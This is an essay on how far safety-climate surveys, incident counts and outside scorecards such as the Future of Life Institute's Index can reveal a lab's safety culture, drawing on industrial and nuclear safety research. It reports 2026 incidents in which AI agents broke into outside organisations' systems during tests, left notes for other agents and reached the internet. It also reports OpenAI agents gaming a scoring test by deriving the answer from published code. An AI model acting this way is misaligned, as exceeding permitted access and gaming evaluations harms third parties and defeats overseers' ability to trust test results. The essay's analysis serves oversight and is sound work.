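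### Accidents also change the answers

Beus and colleagues found that safety climate correlated slightly more strongly with past injuries (−0.29) than with later ones (−0.24). People who have seen a colleague hurt are likely to think less of their managers. An earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke found a stronger correlation with later injuries, but it mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups. Climate and injuries probably influence each other, and the pooled figures can't show which influence is stronger.

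The work itself can also affect both climate scores and injuries. Many climate questionnaires include questions about how dangerous the job is, and roofers will rate their jobs as more dangerous than accountants will rate theirs, however good the roofers' employer is. Beus and colleagues found that such questions inflate the apparent link between climate and injuries. An AI lab that asked staff whether their work was risky would give a low score to the team that tests for cyberattack abilities because of what that team does.

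The timing problem would have been acute for a survey of OpenAI's staff in August 2026. Low scores would have reflected what staff thought of the company after the attack on Hugging Face, and perhaps very little of what they thought of it in May. A lab can tell the two apart only if it already runs the same survey regularly.

Even a well-timed survey goes out of date. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted later injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, and the average period in these studies was only about nine months. In nine months a frontier lab may release several models and hire hundreds of people.

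If safety climate does prevent accidents, it does so through several steps, and the link can weaken at each. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study of hospital staff by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin. A good climate led to stronger motivation and then to safer behaviour, and groups that behaved more safely had fewer accidents the following year. But climate did not directly predict the next year's accidents. He et al. (2019) observe in *How is safety climate formed* that researchers know much less about what produces a good climate than about its effects, so managers have less evidence about how to improve it.

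### Small injuries and rare disasters

Most of this evidence concerns cuts, sprains and falls. When Beus and colleagues looked only at injuries that needed more than first aid, the correlation between climate and later injuries shrank to −0.08. That result comes from just two samples with 50 groups between them, so it is too imprecise to show that climate fails to predict serious injuries. Little research has measured this relationship, and even the injuries it covers, such as a broken wrist, are far less severe than an explosion.

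*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) came closer by comparing safety climate with process-safety incidents over one year. A year is long enough to count small leaks but far too short to study disasters. Morrow and colleagues used emergency shutdowns and inspection findings because serious nuclear accidents are too rare to analyse.

Disasters can be too rare for researchers to test whether safety culture predicts them, even when its effect is large. Suppose an industry has 60 plants. The 30 with a strong culture average one disaster each per 1,000 years, and the 30 with a weak culture average three. The industry would have 0.12 disasters a year, or one about every eight years. Researchers would have to wait more than 80 years for ten cases, even though a weak culture triples the risk.

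Knowledge about culture and disasters therefore comes mostly from investigations held afterwards, with all the problems of hindsight. The exception in Antonsen's study is a survey taken before the Snorre Alpha blowout, which gave favourable results about safety culture. A review published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that evidence that culture affects safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones, and that researchers still had to identify reliable indicators.

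### Why nobody can yet run this test on AI labs

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies. With nine cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, compared with 0.25 for the 63 nuclear sites. A study of nine companies would almost certainly miss a link as strong as those in the nuclear study. Researchers would need about 85 labs to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Morrow and colleagues mention a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations in which the correlations pointed in the expected direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

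AI labs' accident records are no better. American nuclear plants report every emergency shutdown to one regulator under one definition, whereas the number of incidents publicly known at an AI lab depends heavily on how hard the lab looks for them and how much it discloses.

A single large lab could learn more by comparing its own teams. If it had 60 teams, it could survey them regularly and then count events that happen often enough to analyse, such as alerts that nobody answered within an hour or tests that ran without the required monitoring. It would have to adjust the counts for how many tests each team ran. EFCOG (2023), a group of contractors that run US government nuclear sites, describes one contractor that compared its 2017 and 2020 culture surveys with its performance records. With only two surveys, if culture scores rose, they would appear to be linked to anything else that improved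 over the same period. But a lab that made this comparison every six months would, within a few years, learn something about whether its survey scores predict such events.

### The Index and the incidents of summer 2026

Events in 2026 provided an unplanned check on outside grading. The Future of Life Institute's Summer Index, which used evidence up to 3 June, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI narrowly first in Risk Assessment. By the end of July, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

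The Institute never claimed to predict incidents, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. Some of the incidents had also begun before its cut-off but were not yet public. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. Nobody at Anthropic yet knew about its January break-in, so even a grader with access to everything its staff knew would have missed it. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its own audits before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

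The four companies whose models are known to have broken into outside systems during tests (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) also ranked highest in the Index. If the incidents had been spread at random among the nine companies, with four affected, the chance of this would have been 1 in 126. This doesn't show that good safety practice causes break-ins, because these companies also have some of the most capable models and run many hacking tests, three of them used the same contractor, and journalists watch them closely. A lab that never tests a model's hacking ability can't have an accident during such a test. Companies earn credit for testing in the Risk Assessment domain, so a high grade there may go with more opportunities for this kind of incident.

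The Index's written comments were more useful than its grades. Reviewers warned that companies were neglecting the risks of internal use, and noted that OpenAI's external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Institute advised OpenAI to assess those risks before such use began. The indicator for monitoring models inside the company is part of the Existential Safety category, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic got more than a D+. A reader who had looked at that category would have been less surprised by what happened in July, but still wouldn't have known which lab to worry about most.

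A fairer test would need reviewers to make predictions in advance. With each edition, they could state the probability that each company will have a specified kind of incident within six months, and explain how they will adjust for the number of tests the company runs. After several years, anyone could check whether the incidents they considered 20% likely happened about 20% of the time.

### Adding up weak signs

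Since no single indicator is strong, observers have to combine several. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a lab's culture is weak, and then learns that its staff survey was below average, its safety team is losing people unusually fast, and one of its products has failed conspicuously. If each sign has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the three are independent, the odds become

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 to 1

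or a probability of about 77%. But if the observer has really read three articles about the same product failure, there is only one sign, and the probability is 60%.

Real evidence usually falls between these cases. People may have left the safety team because of the product failure, and the survey may have gone out the week after the failure. An observer can ask how surprising each sign would be to someone who already knew about the others.

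Observers must also count the signs that point the other way. For example, an observer might start from even odds and have ten independent indicators, each with a ratio of 1.5 when it is bad and 1 ÷ 1.5 when it is good. If three are bad and seven are good, a critic who lists only the bad ones will arrive at 77%, while someone who counts all ten will arrive at about 16%. A company's press office can make the opposite error by listing only the good ones. With signs this weak, an observer would need eight that all agreed to get past 95%.

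### Rewards for low numbers

As far as is known, nobody's bonus depended on the answers in the nuclear study, and the published paper doesn't identify individual plants. The correlations might not hold if a regulator started punishing low scores. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Rewarding low injury rates is the standard workplace-safety example of turning a measure into a target. Suppose a company pays each member of a 20-person crew $500 if nobody reports an injury that quarter. If a worker reports a sprained wrist, the crew loses $10,000, and everyone will know who reported it. The company's reported injury rate may fall without any injuries being prevented. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two-thirds of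 workplace injuries and illnesses went unreported, for reasons that included fear of discipline and of losing rewards. The figure doesn't show how much of the underreporting was due to bonuses alone.

A target can mislead even when the numbers are accurate. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for its owner, Transocean. The following year, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and it paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. After an outcry, the senior executives donated their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

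Even when a number is hard to hide, rewarding people for it can make them act less safely. A nuclear plant can't conceal an emergency shutdown, but an operator whose bonus depends on having few of them may hesitate when the reactor ought to stop. An AI lab that rewarded managers for uninterrupted training would give them the same reason to hesitate before pausing a run.

A test of OpenAI's agents is another example. It scored them on finding a hidden piece of text, which was supposed to prove that they had broken into a program. OpenAI found that most of the agents had already worked out the right text from published code, without breaking into anything. Some kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring software also checked their method.

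### How a lab could game each indicator

A lab under pressure to look safe could improve most public indicators without becoming any safer. Some of the changes below would be dishonest, but others would only require managers to focus on what outsiders look at.

| Indicator | How a lab could improve it cheaply | What would be harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Few public incidents | Monitor less, or record a break-in as a fault in the test | An outsider's search of old records |
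| A thick system card | Add pages about tests the model passes easily | Results for every test on a list published before testing began |
| High staff retention | Pay in shares that people lose if they leave | Interviews with departing safety staff by an outside firm |
| A good survey score | Tie managers' bonuses to it, so that they lean on their teams | Questions about particular events, checked against records |
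| Many internal reports | Ask every team to file trivial ones | A sample of serious reports, followed to the fix |
| A cancelled launch | Announce the end of a model that would have sold badly | Dated test results, and evidence of what the cancellation cost |

Scorecards have the same weakness. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Index are whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could do both in an afternoon. Answering the survey would not hurt a company, though signing the statement might hurt one whose business depends on building superintelligence.

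The hardest evidence to fake usually comes from records that staff made before they knew anyone would check them. A lab can write a new policy this week, but it can't easily invent two years of consistent messages, test logs and repair dates. Who chooses the records matters just as much. Managers who pick ten transcripts for an evaluator can leave out the worst, but if the evaluator picks ten at random from millions, the managers would have to clean up the whole collection.

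Anthropic's agreement with METR in September 2026 went some way towards this. It covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks, which Anthropic said it would extend for as long as METR thought necessary. Those terms would have been much riskier for a lab with a lot to hide than a request for another policy document.

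Disclosures that harm the lab making them are also fairly hard to fake, but less so once outsiders reward them. If a lab earned credit on scorecards for admitting mistakes, it could regularly publish small, harmless ones and keep quiet about the rest. Assessors can make this harder by varying what they check without notice. For example, they might ask for every severe alert from one randomly chosen week and trace what was done about each one. To do well, a lab would have to handle its alerts properly all year.
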